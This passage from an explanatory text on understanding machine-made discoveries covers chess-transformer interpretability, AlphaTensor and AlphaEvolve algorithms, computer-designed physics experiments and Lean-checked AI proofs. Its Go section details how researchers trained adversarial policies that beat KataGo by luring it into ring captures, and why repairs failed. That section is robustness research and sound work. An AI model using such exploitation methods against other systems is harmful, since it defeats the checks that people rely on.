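Researchers have since turned to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that now uses a transformer. It processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes words. Each attention layer has several heads, which carry information from one square to another. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Erik Jenner and colleagues that one of Leela's networks had learned to look ahead, with heads that specialise in particular pieces. The finding goes further than a probe for checkmate threats because it identifies parts of the mechanism, but it covers only certain heads.

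In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow whole decisions through BT4, a Leela network. Without tree search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

Single units often mix unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a substitute for each attention and feed-forward part of the network. Each substitute imitates its part's output using 16,384 features, of which only 30 can be active on a square at once. This limit encourages each feature to represent one thing. Three chess players rated how consistent the features' activity was on a scale from 1 to 5. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own units.

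In the position that the researchers studied most closely, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A white bishop on d3 protects the queen there. BT4 gives the winning move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture on g7. The researchers changed individual features to find out why:

- **The bishop.** Several features on h7 take in information from the bishop's square. When the researchers cut this connection, the probability of the winning move fell to 23.4%.
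- **The black rook.** Another feature marks squares that the rook on f7 defends. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability fell to 9.3%.
- **White's own pawn on g2.** This pawn plays no part in the checkmate. When the researchers switched off the feature that detects it, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%.

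The effects of the bishop and the rook match what a chess teacher would say about the position. The effect of the pawn is more useful to know because it reveals an error that nobody would have guessed from the board. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn makes the network overvalue defence and miss the win. Their evidence for the steps in between is weaker. Switching off the pawn feature raised the probability of the winning move by more than 60 percentage points, but altering the features that supposedly connect the pawn to the decision changed the probabilities of individual moves by less than four. How the pawn feature affects the decision is therefore still mostly unexplained.

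The substitutes span all 15 layers and contain 491,520 features in total. The researchers list 21 that they checked against explicit rules. The feature for an enemy knight followed its rule perfectly. Another feature marks squares where White's queen or rook could deliver checkmate, and 64.5% of its activity fitted the rule. A third was usually correct when it marked the starting square of the network's preferred move, but it was active on only 1.7% of such squares, so the rule covers far more squares than the feature marks. The substitutes are also imperfect copies, leaving up to 40% of the variation in each part's output unexplained.

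### Chess networks that are easier to read

A model's architecture affects how much of it researchers can interpret. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that people designed around the geometry of the board. Ordinary attention compares the contents of squares. Chessformer adds a component that adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. In one example, a white rook's ordinary attention picks out important pieces, while the added component picks out squares that a rook could reach. Together they highlight a black knight that is pinned and can't safely move.

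Adopting this architecture raised Leela Chess Zero's strength by more than 100 Elo points. Monroe and colleagues also used it for Maia-3, a family of networks that predict human moves. The largest predicts 57.1% of them correctly, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system, which has more than four times as many weights. These gains suggest that a network can be readable without being weaker. The researchers report readable features for familiar tactics such as forks and for lesser-known patterns. These features make parts of the network easier to interpret but don't explain the whole. Lin and colleagues class an earlier draft of this analysis among work that examines separate parts of a network without following a decision from start to finish.

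Litman covered one type of component completely, in a Maia-3 network that imitates people and is not superhuman. The network takes a player's rating as an input, so he could vary its level of play without changing its weights. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. If m_ℓ is the total change caused by the heads of layer ℓ, the average depth of the computation is

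$$\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,m_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell}m_{\ell}}$$

If the heads in layer 2 cause a total change of 1 and those in layer 4 a change of 3, the average depth weighted by these changes is 3.5. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. It also increased for quiet moves and blunders, so the network's growing confidence in good moves does not explain the increase. A mechanism found at one setting may therefore work partly in other layers at another.

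This experiment shows which heads matter but not what they compute. It also leaves out the feed-forward parts. Switching off one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other. Lin and colleagues had this problem with BT4, where similar features in different layers did the same job and removing any one had little effect. Thompson's program had missed important cells in his circuit for much the same reason.

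### The dispute over complete explanations

Researchers disagree about how readable neural networks are in general. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, an early study of mechanisms inside image networks, wrote an essay on the question in October 2026. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that a complete picture is hard to guarantee.

The chess studies support Nanda's objection, although they also show that partial explanations can be good. Researchers can confirm a mechanism they have found by changing it and watching the move probabilities shift, as Lin and colleagues did with the rook. They have no comparable test for whether they have found every mechanism. Labelling more of BT4's features would leave less unknown, but the substitutes would still omit part of what the network computes. Nobody knows whether that part is unimportant or contains the cause of a rare blunder.

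A grandmaster can benefit from one new idea even without understanding the rest of AlphaZero. But to be sure that a network will never make a certain kind of mistake, people would need to know that no unexamined part can cause it, and none of these studies shows that.

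## A weakness in superhuman Go programs that strength had hidden

Researchers used KataGo to measure how professional Go players improved, because it is far stronger than any person. Yet a program that loses to amateurs can beat KataGo in nearly every game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained this program, which they call an adversary.

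### Training an opponent to find mistakes

KataGo learned by self-play, but the adversary played only against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

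The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore first had it play an early, weak version of KataGo that used no tree search. Each time the adversary won a set share of its games, they switched to a later version of KataGo or gave KataGo more search.

The first weakness they found was in how KataGo ends a game. A game is over when both players pass in turn. KataGo passed while a few enemy stones still stood in its territory, and under the rules it was using, that territory then didn't count. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games, although after its last move it put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The researchers fixed this by barring KataGo from passing while the result could still change. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness,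 which also works without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one line of play that the tree search tries. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The 10-million-visit row is based on only 50 games, so its true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but search clearly helps without removing the weakness. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions it could still have won, it chose a losing move in all five.

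The adversary plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 online games against the public it had a beginner's rank. By the Elo formula, a program that loses to amateurs should almost never beat one that defeats professionals, but this one does, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### The same plan without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its plan himself. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help. He was playing a version that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a professional to beat practically anyone. The plan therefore doesn't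 depend on exact moves that only a computer could find.

### A ring of stones

In Go, the empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. A stone in the middle of an empty board has four. Connected stones share their liberties, and the opponent captures them all by filling the last one. In this position, X is a black stone, O a white stone and a dot an empty point:

```
O O O . O O O
O X X X X X O
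O X O O O X O
. X O O O X O
O X O . O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O . O O
```

The 16 black stones form a ring around eight white ones, with three liberties outside the ring and one inside. If the white stones outside are safe, White can capture the ring in four moves by filling the three outside points and then the inside one. Black can prevent this with a single move on the inside point, which captures the eight white stones and leaves the ring plenty of room. If Black plays elsewhere for three turns after White starts, Black loses all 16 stones.

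The adversary places a small group that looks lost, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary slowly surrounds that ring while KataGo often plays elsewhere. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary started to encircle the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved it until move 189. The researchers judge that even someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move.

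### The cause inside the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. Each convolution covers only a small patch of the board, so information about a group's liberties has to spread from stone to stone through many layers. In a group without a loop, it stops at the ends, but in a ring it can travel all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties again. The four liberties in the diagram would become eight after two laps and twelve after three, and the network would judge the ring to be very safe.

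Nobody has confirmed this by tracing such a count through the network, but there is good evidence that the ring shape itself matters. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without changing the best moves or the number of liberties. Many versions of KataGo then gave a very different evaluation.

The researchers also compared the network's activity before and after such a change. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels (the outputs of single filters) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels also differed between the original network and one that had trained on ring positions, but they did not react when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken. These channels therefore respond to rings, but the misjudgement may begin earlier, since the two networks already differ noticeably by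 layer 21. Testing whether the channels cause the mistake would require altering their activity and seeing whether the evaluation improves, as Lin and colleagues did with features of a chess network.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same plan. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. All of these programs probably use convolutions and learned largely from self-play, so either feature could be the common cause.

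### Three attempts at repair

Wu tried to teach KataGo about rings. From December 2022, a small fraction of its self-play games (0.08% at first) started from ring positions he had selected by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

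Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The last column of the table compares the total computation used for the adversary with the total used for the program it attacked.

| Program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
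| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer instead of convolutions | not given | 78% | 467% |

**Training on ring positions** worked well against attacks Wu already had. After he added positions from the adversary that had won 65% of its games, its win rate fell to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75% of its games against the new version. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones even though a rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from capturing one back. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

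To cover more variants of the attack, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. The final program beat the adversaries from earlier rounds but often lost to the last one. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and had less than 5% as much training as the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repaired program was also weaker in ordinary games, losing 66% of them to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

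To test whether convolutions caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a transformer, using only its own self-play games. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and after further training won 78% at 65,536. Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness. This comparison is less complete than the others because the transformer had far less training than KataGo, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They mention that another group's program, which combines convolutions with a transformer, handled ring positions better but still got some wrong.

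Self-play is now the leading suspected cause of the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never see a ring under attack, because neither side has learned that attacking it would work. But this is also a conjecture, and showing the network many rings did not fix the problem. People see little difference between the adversaries' variants and can defend against all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

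### What years of winning could not show

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it to analyse their games. Some Go programmers knew that ring-shaped groups could confuse such programs. Nobody seems to have known that an opponent could bring one about in almost every game. Match results did not reveal this because they measure an average. If w(σ) is KataGo's share of wins against opponent σ, and p(σ) is how often it meets that opponent, then

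$$\text{average}=\sum_{\sigma}p(\sigma)\,w(\sigma),\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{\sigma}w(\sigma)$$

A Go program can have an excellent average win rate despite a terrible worst case if it never plays an opponent that can exploit its weakness. Wang and colleagues looked for such an opponent and showed that KataGo's worst-case win rate at 4,096 visits is 2.7% or lower.

Failing to find an attack is much weaker evidence than finding one. In the nine-round experiment, the programs from rounds 5, 6 and 8 held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the adversary from the ninth round later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. To rule out every attack, people would need a proof that covers all positions, which is the aim of formal verification.

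KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning didn't reveal the problem either until it was too late. The adversary's network made more cautious estimates that changed more gradually, so a second program trained in a different way might give a warning.

People could also have helped, but only at the right moment. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can almost always avoid its losing mistakes. But their definition assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in. A real supervisor would have to choose without that knowledge, and an amateur who overruled KataGo whenever its moves looked wrong would usually make things worse. The operators at the Hoogovens steel mill had the same difficulty. Now that people know about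 rings, they have a specific reason to intervene, which they can check by counting liberties even if they play worse than KataGo.

Such rings hardly ever occur in ordinary games, so the weakness sometimes matters little. If a ring decided one ordinary game in 10,000, removing the weakness would raise KataGo's average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A professional who studies openings with KataGo loses little by ignoring it. The weakness also probably didn't distort Shin and colleagues' averages over millions of professional moves, since the players in those games weren't trying to mislead KataGo.

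A weakness confined to rare positions still matters when someone can choose the situations a program faces and gains from its mistakes, because those positions then become common. It also matters when another program searches for whatever KataGo scores highly, since a search for new Go strategies could then settle on positions that KataGo overrates. If a single failure would be disastrous, even a rare one matters, whether or not anyone causes it on purpose. In all these cases, developers have reason to look for an attack before others do, and finding one can take much less computation than building the program. An early version of the ring adversary, trained with 4.7% of KataGo's computation, already won about 65% of its games at 4,096 visits.

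## Algorithms and experiments that can be checked without being explained

KataGo's years of winning tested it only against the opponents it had met, but a page of algebra can prove that some other products of automated search work for every possible input. Algorithms for multiplying matrices are the clearest example, because anyone who can expand brackets can prove that one is correct without knowing how a person or a program found it.

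A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. If a₁₂ stands for the entry in row 1, column 2 of A, the top-left entry of the product of two 2×2 matrices is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The product has four such entries, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. Saving even one multiplication is useful because a program can cut two large matrices into four blocks each and treat the blocks as entries, and multiplying large blocks takes far longer than adding them.

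### Strassen's seven products

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs only seven multiplications:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_2&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}\\
m_3&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_4&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & m_6&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_7&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

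The four entries of the result then take only additions and subtractions:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11}&=m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12}&=m_3+m_5\\
c_{21}&=m_2+m_4 & c_{22}&=m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

To check the top-left entry, expand the four products in it:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=a_{11}b_{11}+a_{11}b_{22}+a_{22}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{22}\\
m_4&=a_{22}b_{21}-a_{22}b_{11}\\
-m_5&=-a_{11}b_{22}-a_{12}b_{22}\\
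m_7&=a_{12}b_{21}+a_{12}b_{22}-a_{22}b_{21}-a_{22}b_{22}
\end{aligned}$$

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, which leaves a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, as it should. The other three entries work out in the same way. No step reverses the order of a product, so the algebra also holds when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. A program that uses the method twice can multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

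The check does not show how anyone could have thought of the seven products. In *Designing Strassen's Algorithm* (2017), Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore remark that the products seem to come out of thin air. They derive the method from three arrows that point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, and the saving follows from the triangle's symmetry. Their explanation came 48 years after the algorithm, and extending it to larger matrices did not produce the best known algorithms.

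### A game for one player

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a game and trained a program, AlphaTensor, to play it.

The board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Cell (i, j, k) contains 1 if the product of A's i-th entry and B's j-th entry is one of the terms added to get the k-th entry of the result, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices the grid has 64 cells, and eight of them contain 1.

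Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses three lists of numbers: u for the mix of A's entries in the first factor, v for the mix of B's entries in the second, and w for the entries of the result that use the product. The move then changes every cell:

$$T_{ijk}\;\leftarrow\;T_{ijk}-u_i\,v_j\,w_k$$

The player has to bring every cell to 0 and loses a point for each move, so the shortest algorithm gets the best score. A finished game is also a proof, because its moves add up exactly to the starting grid.

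In Strassen's m₁, all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1). As an opening move, it clears two of the eight 1s but puts −1 in six cells that held 0. The position looks worse, so a player who only tried to clear cells would reject the move.

For 4×4 matrices, each of the three lists has 16 numbers. If the player can choose each number from −2 to 2, there are 5^48 possible moves, or about 3.6 × 10^33. AlphaTensor searched them much as AlphaZero searches chess moves, by combining a neural network with a tree search. The team also gave it practice boards made by adding up random moves, so that each board had a known solution. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that AlphaTensor began without any known algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's algorithm along the way.

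AlphaTensor multiplied 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, which has just the numbers 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0. An algorithm can rely on two equal terms cancelling when added in that arithmetic, but not in ordinary arithmetic. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor got no lower than 49 multiplications, although it found more than 14,000 different algorithms that use 49. It did better on matrices of other shapes. Weights & Biases' *AlphaTensor* gives the example of multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one, which takes 100 multiplications by the ordinary method, 80 by the best human method and 76 by AlphaTensor's.

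Mathematicians could improve on these results without explaining them. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's algorithm for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 and cut it from 96 multiplications to 95. They went on to develop a simple search that rewrites two products at a time. If (u, v, w) stands for one multiplication and another has the same u, then

$$(u,v,w)+(u,v',w')=(u,\,v+v',\,w)+(u,\,v',\,w'-w)$$

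Both sides give the same total, so the algorithm stays correct. A program makes such changes at random until two products share two of their three lists. It can then merge the two products into one and save a multiplication.

### AlphaEvolve and the complex numbers

In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a more general system. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for algorithms, and that program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

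The algorithm uses complex numbers, which include i, the square root of −1. It also gives correct results for matrices of real numbers, but the intermediate steps still involve complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three multiplications of real numbers.

The record also depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had already published a method that takes 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. It uses the identity

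$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)-a_1a_2-b_1b_2$$

and saves work by reusing the last two products in several entries. Expanding the brackets gives b₂a₂ where the left side has a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's method fails on blocks. AlphaEvolve's works on them.

Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). They used the fact that one algorithm yields many others. For any invertible matrices P, Q and R,

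$$(P^{-1}AQ)(Q^{-1}BR)=P^{-1}(AB)R$$

so a program can transform the inputs, multiply them with the known algorithm and undo the transformation at the end. The mathematicians looked for P, Q and R that would turn AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into fractions. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's algorithm for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices, which has 63 multiplications. There it was enough to multiply certain rows and columns by i, and they narrowed the search with a group of four symmetries that leave the algorithm unchanged. The complex numbers were therefore a matter of how AlphaEvolve had written its algorithms down. Why 48 multiplications are enough is a harder question, which this work does not answer.

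| 4×4 algorithm | Multiplications | Numbers it works for |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method used twice (1969) | 49 | all |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | complex |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) | 48 | all that can be halved |

The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, six levels of splitting reduce the number of multiplications by about 12%.

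Google uses other programs that AlphaEvolve wrote. According to Novikov and colleagues, one assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It gives each machine the score

$$-\left(x+y+\frac{x}{y}+\frac{y}{x}\right)$$

where x is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and y the share of its free memory. A job that would take 20% of each scores −2.4. On a machine where it would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory, it scores −4.75, so the first machine gets the job. The two fractions add up to the least when x and y are equal, which helps to avoid machines with idle processors and no memory left. The team preferred this rule to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it. Here, then, a search produced a design that people can understand, although they still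 have to measure how much capacity it saves.

Another of AlphaEvolve's programs sped up a key calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a Google chip. Engineers could check that the new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one, a much stronger check than they have for the scheduling rule.

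### A learning rule that has no proof

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used search to find a rule for reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), published in *Nature*, many agents play games while a separate network supplies the rule. This network receives an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions to move towards. A program then changes the network's weights so that agents using it earn more reward.

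The resulting rule, DiscoRL, beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari video games, which the researchers had used to train it. It also beat several leading rules on games not used in the search. But nobody can check it by expanding it and comparing the outcome with a correct answer, because there is no formula for learning well. Researchers can only test it on more tasks, where it may still fail.

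The researchers did find out something about how the rule works. The second network, rather than a person, determines what the agents should predict, and some of these predictions change shortly before a large reward. The rule also uses an agent's later predictions to set targets for its earlier ones, a technique that human designers have used for decades. These observations make the rule less strange but don't show where it will fail.

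### Quantum experiments from a computer

Physicists can check a proposed experiment by simulating it or by building it. Mario Krenn began using programs to design experiments around 2014, as a doctoral student in Vienna. He and his colleagues wanted to entangle three photons, which means linking them so that measurements on them agree in ways that measurements on separate photons could not. They wanted each photon to have three possible values instead of the usual two, but had not found a set-up that would do this.

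Krenn's program Melvin combined mirrors, crystals and other optical parts at random, used quantum theory to calculate the photons' final state, and kept the arrangements that gave the desired one. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn and colleagues, 2016) describes the program and the solution it found. In 2018, members of the group reported producing the state in the laboratory with a method inspired by Melvin.

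Researchers took longer to see the ideas in Melvin's designs. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2017) describes a general technique that Krenn and colleagues discovered by analysing the program's output. The experimenter lines up the photons' paths so that nobody can tell which crystal a pair came from. Physicists had already lined up paths this way in simpler experiments in the early 1990s.

Once they had recognised it, they could describe such experiments with a diagram that anyone can check. Suppose there are four detectors, a, b, c and d, and the experimenters count only events in which all four register one photon each. Four crystals can each emit a pair of photons:

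- One crystal sends its photons to a and b and another to c and d, and these photons all have the value 0.
- One crystal sends its photons to a and c and another to b and d, and these photons all have the value 1.

All four detectors respond only if crystals ab and cd fire together, or ac and bd do, because any other two crystals leave a detector empty. Since nothing reveals which two fired, the photons end up in a combination of "all 0" and "all 1", a well-known entangled state. Krenn and colleagues built this picture into a later program, described in *Conceptual Understanding through Efficient Automated Design of Quantum Optical Experiments* (2021). After finding a working design, the program deletes connections until it cannot remove any more without breaking it, so that people have less to decipher.

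### Detectors that nobody has built

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves down two 4-kilometre arms, and compare them when they return. A passing wave changes the arms' length by less than a thousandth of the width of a proton, so a good design has to keep noise extremely low.

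In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program that started with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters and adjusted them all at once. A simulator calculated how much noise each version would have at different frequencies. The best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space covered by a planned human design. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so this means seeing about 3.7 times as far. The researchers published 50 of the designs for others to study.

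Anil Ananthaswamy describes their reaction in the *Quanta* article *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025). Adhikari thought the early designs were a mess, without symmetry or beauty. The physicists took months to understand why one design had an extra 3-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The ring reduced quantum noise using a principle that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. Adhikari estimated that it could have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start. For other designs in the collection, the physicists know what gain the simulator predicts but not which principle produces it.

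The simulation result is good evidence, because the physics of light and mirrors is well established, but it is weaker evidence than expanding Strassen's products. A simulator includes only the disturbances its programmers entered, and a search can exploit whatever they left out, as Thompson's circuits exploited his measuring equipment. The same limit applies to new theories in physics. In a *New York Times* article that appears in 聯合新聞網's *AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎*, Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller point out that neither people nor AI models can make major breakthroughs in physics by thought alone, because only observations can show which of several consistent theories is true.

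### Whether checking is enough

Krenn doesn't think working designs are enough. *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (72news.ru, 2026) reports his view from an excerpt of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* in MIT Technology Review. He expects computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this completely unacceptable because he sees the purpose of physics as understanding things from first principles. He sees a way out in tools that break a solution into pieces small enough for people to follow, and he thinks neural networks may provide them.

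In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter worries more about whether people can use AI discoveries than about understanding for its own sake. He fears that AI systems will express their discoveries in concepts that don't match human ones, and will produce so many that laboratories and regulators can't use them. He proposes new archives for machine-made findings and systems built only to explain them.

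The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* that human science has looked for laws short enough to write down, but that nature may also contain useful patterns too complex for anyone to hold in mind. He suggests that AI could find and apply those patterns even if it could never explain them. His example is language, which programs now handle well although nobody could write down its laws. The Living Library's description of Huckins's book gives other examples, including AI predictions that help paralysed people to speak again.

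Carter's own example partly supports this reply. Millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, and after about 70 years scientists still don't fully understand how it works. So when Carter writes that discoveries "that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", he can't mean that users need to know the mechanism. But if a machine-made finding is expressed in unfamiliar concepts, people might not know what it is supposed to do, so they couldn't run the trial that would make an explanation unnecessary.

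Krenn's experience also suggests that an explanation can be useful even to someone who cares only about results. Melvin's designs solved the problems he had set one at a time, but once the physicists recognised the idea of shared paths, they could devise a whole family of experiments. For a single detector that performs well in tests, an explanation may not be worth the months it takes.

According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, the Yale physicist Logan Wright lets Claude control the laser pulses in an experiment on a rubidium atom, and Claude can do in a night what would take people a week. Wright expects AI to soon design an experiment that people can't comprehend. It is still unclear whether the results of such an experiment would count as science.

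### Proofs by machine, and what they prove

Mathematicians already have results that they can check but not yet explain. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Many other AI-written proofs have had no such check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Only 290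 results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For many of the other results with Lean code, people had not yet run all the necessary tests. Three papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

A Lean check establishes that the proof is valid for the statement in the code, so someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance:

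$$a^n+b^n\ne c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers }a,b,c\text{ and all }n\ge3$$

A Lean statement that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in the natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A wrong statement that is true and easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof. One of OpenAI's papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

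For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the statement in Lean's standard library long before the proof existed, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other theorems need far more preparation. The Xena blog describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, also AI-generated, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into such code on a large scale, but warn that a hurried effort would probably do lasting damage.

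An incorrect standard can also make correct answers look wrong. The News International reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers from AI models that physics tests had marked wrong, and found only 12 real physics errors. Most of the problems were in the tests, which contained ambiguous definitions and incorrect reference answers.

Expanding the algebra proves that a matrix multiplication algorithm is correct for exact numbers, but computers round nearly every result, and some fast algorithms let the rounding errors grow more than others. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improves the accuracy of an earlier algorithm while keeping its 48 multiplications. Both pass the same check by expansion, so an engineer who needs accurate results also has to set a limit on rounding error and check that the algorithm stays within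 it.

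## A computed strategy for avoiding aircraft collisions, and how it was certified

Aviation authorities have approved a strategy for avoiding mid-air collisions that a computer, rather than an engineer, worked out. They did so although no mathematical proof can show that a system will prevent collisions, because pilots react differently and instruments measure imperfectly. The strategy is the core of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing since the late 2000s with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations.

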